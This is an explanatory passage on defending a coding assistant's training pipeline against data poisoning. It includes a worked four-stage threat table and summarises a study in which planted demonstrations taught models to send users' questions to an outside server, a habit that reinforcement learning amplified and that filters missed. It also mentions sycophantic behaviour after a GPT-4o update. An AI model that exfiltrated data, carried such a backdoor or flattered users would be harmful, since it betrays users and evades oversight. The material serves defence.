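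**Rollback**, a point on the checklist by Marshall and colleagues, means returning to an earlier model. Because disputes arrive late, the payment company needs to keep at least 30 nightly models, plus enough to cover the time an investigation takes. Rollback is easy when a clean version exists, as it did when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. It doesn't help if every saved model inherited the same backdoor from pre-training.

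These controls also need people to run them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* cites two interview studies. In one, covering 28 organisations, most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. In the other, 72 practitioners had low awareness of the threats because their work prioritised functionality. A simple automatic limit may therefore protect a company better than a sophisticated detector that nobody maintains.

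### A coding assistant trained in four stages

Suppose a developer trains an AI coding assistant on web text, then on demonstrations (sample solutions written by people), then with human ratings, and finally with rewards from automatic tests. The developer wants to keep its users' programs secure and their code private. The amounts of data are invented.

| Field | Web text | Demonstrations | Human ratings | Automatic tests |
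|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The next word in 1 billion documents | 20,000 sample solutions | 40,000 choices between two answers | Pass or fail on 10,000 tasks |
| Who can change it | Anyone who publishes pages or code | Contractors who write solutions | Contractors who rate answers | People who write tasks, tests or shared tools |
| Attack budget | 250 to 1,000,000 documents (0.000025% to 0.1%) | 50 to 200 solutions (0.25% to 1%) | 200 to 2,000 choices (0.5% to 5%) | 50 to 200 tasks (0.5% to 2%) |
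| Attacker's goal | Integrity: insecure code whenever a user mentions a certain library | Confidentiality: the assistant sends users' code to an outside server | Integrity: insecure code when a certain phrase appears | Integrity: code that passes the tests but has a hidden flaw |
| Visible symptom | The same flaw keeps appearing with that library | Rare network calls become common during the last stage | Second raters disagree about answers to prompts with the phrase | Scores rise on the training tests but not on separate ones |
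| Test | Continue pre-training with 0, 250, 2,500 and 25,000 documents that recommend a harmless coding habit | Plant 50, 100 and 200 solutions that contact a harmless server | Reverse 200, 800 and 2,000 choices | Change 50, 100 and 200 tests to reward a harmless habit |

After each test, the developer runs all the remaining stages and measures the finished assistant.

This example compares an outsider, who can publish on the web but has no dealings with the developer, with a contractor, who writes demonstrations and some of the automatic tests. Each score below is access multiplied by the chance of success, with damage assumed to be equal. All the scores are guesses and should be replaced by test results.

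| Stage | Outsider | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.9 × 0.1 = **0.09** | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Demonstrations | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.9 × 0.6 = **0.54** |
| Human ratings | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Automatic tests | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

The developer should defend against the outsider by protecting the web text first, with records of where it came from and limits on how much is taken from each source. Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking that code uses functions that exist. Judging by their figures, this check alone would not distinguish Poison Fountain's code from real code. Among Python files that used the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of the real ones referred to something that does not exist in it. Running the code against trusted tests would catch more of the broken logic but would take much more work.

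This ranking could change. If the developer downloads its programming tasks from a public collection, the outsider's access to the last stage might be 0.2 instead of 0.1. The score for automatic tests would then be 0.12, which would put that stage first. The developer can settle this by finding out who wrote the tasks.

For defending against the contractor, the demonstrations are by far the highest priority. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed how such an attack could work in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They planted demonstrations in which a model sent the user's question to an outside server and used the reply in its answer. After training on these demonstrations, the two models they tested contacted the server at most 0.2% of the time. The next stage was ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Because the server gave correct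 answers, the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the training tasks and between 13% and 30% on other questions, although nobody had altered the tasks or the rewards.

The amount of data an attacker must poison for this attack is uncertain. In one experiment, a model with 2% of its demonstrations poisoned never developed the habit, but according to the paper's appendix, the poisoned share was below 1% in every experiment. Versions of the attack with a trigger needed fewer poisoned examples.

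General safety checks missed the behaviour. A filter for harmful content flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, but none of those 13 contacted the server. A language model acting as auditor flagged 22 answers, one of them correctly. Lai and colleagues think that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls.

The developer should therefore check each contractor's demonstrations separately and have different people write the automatic tests. The developer should also block network access during reinforcement learning, except to approved addresses, because the attack cannot grow if the model never reaches the server. The main backdoor test should come after the last stage, because the habit can appear late. In one of the two models, it did not appear during the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but by step 300 the model was contacting the server on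 nearly every training task.
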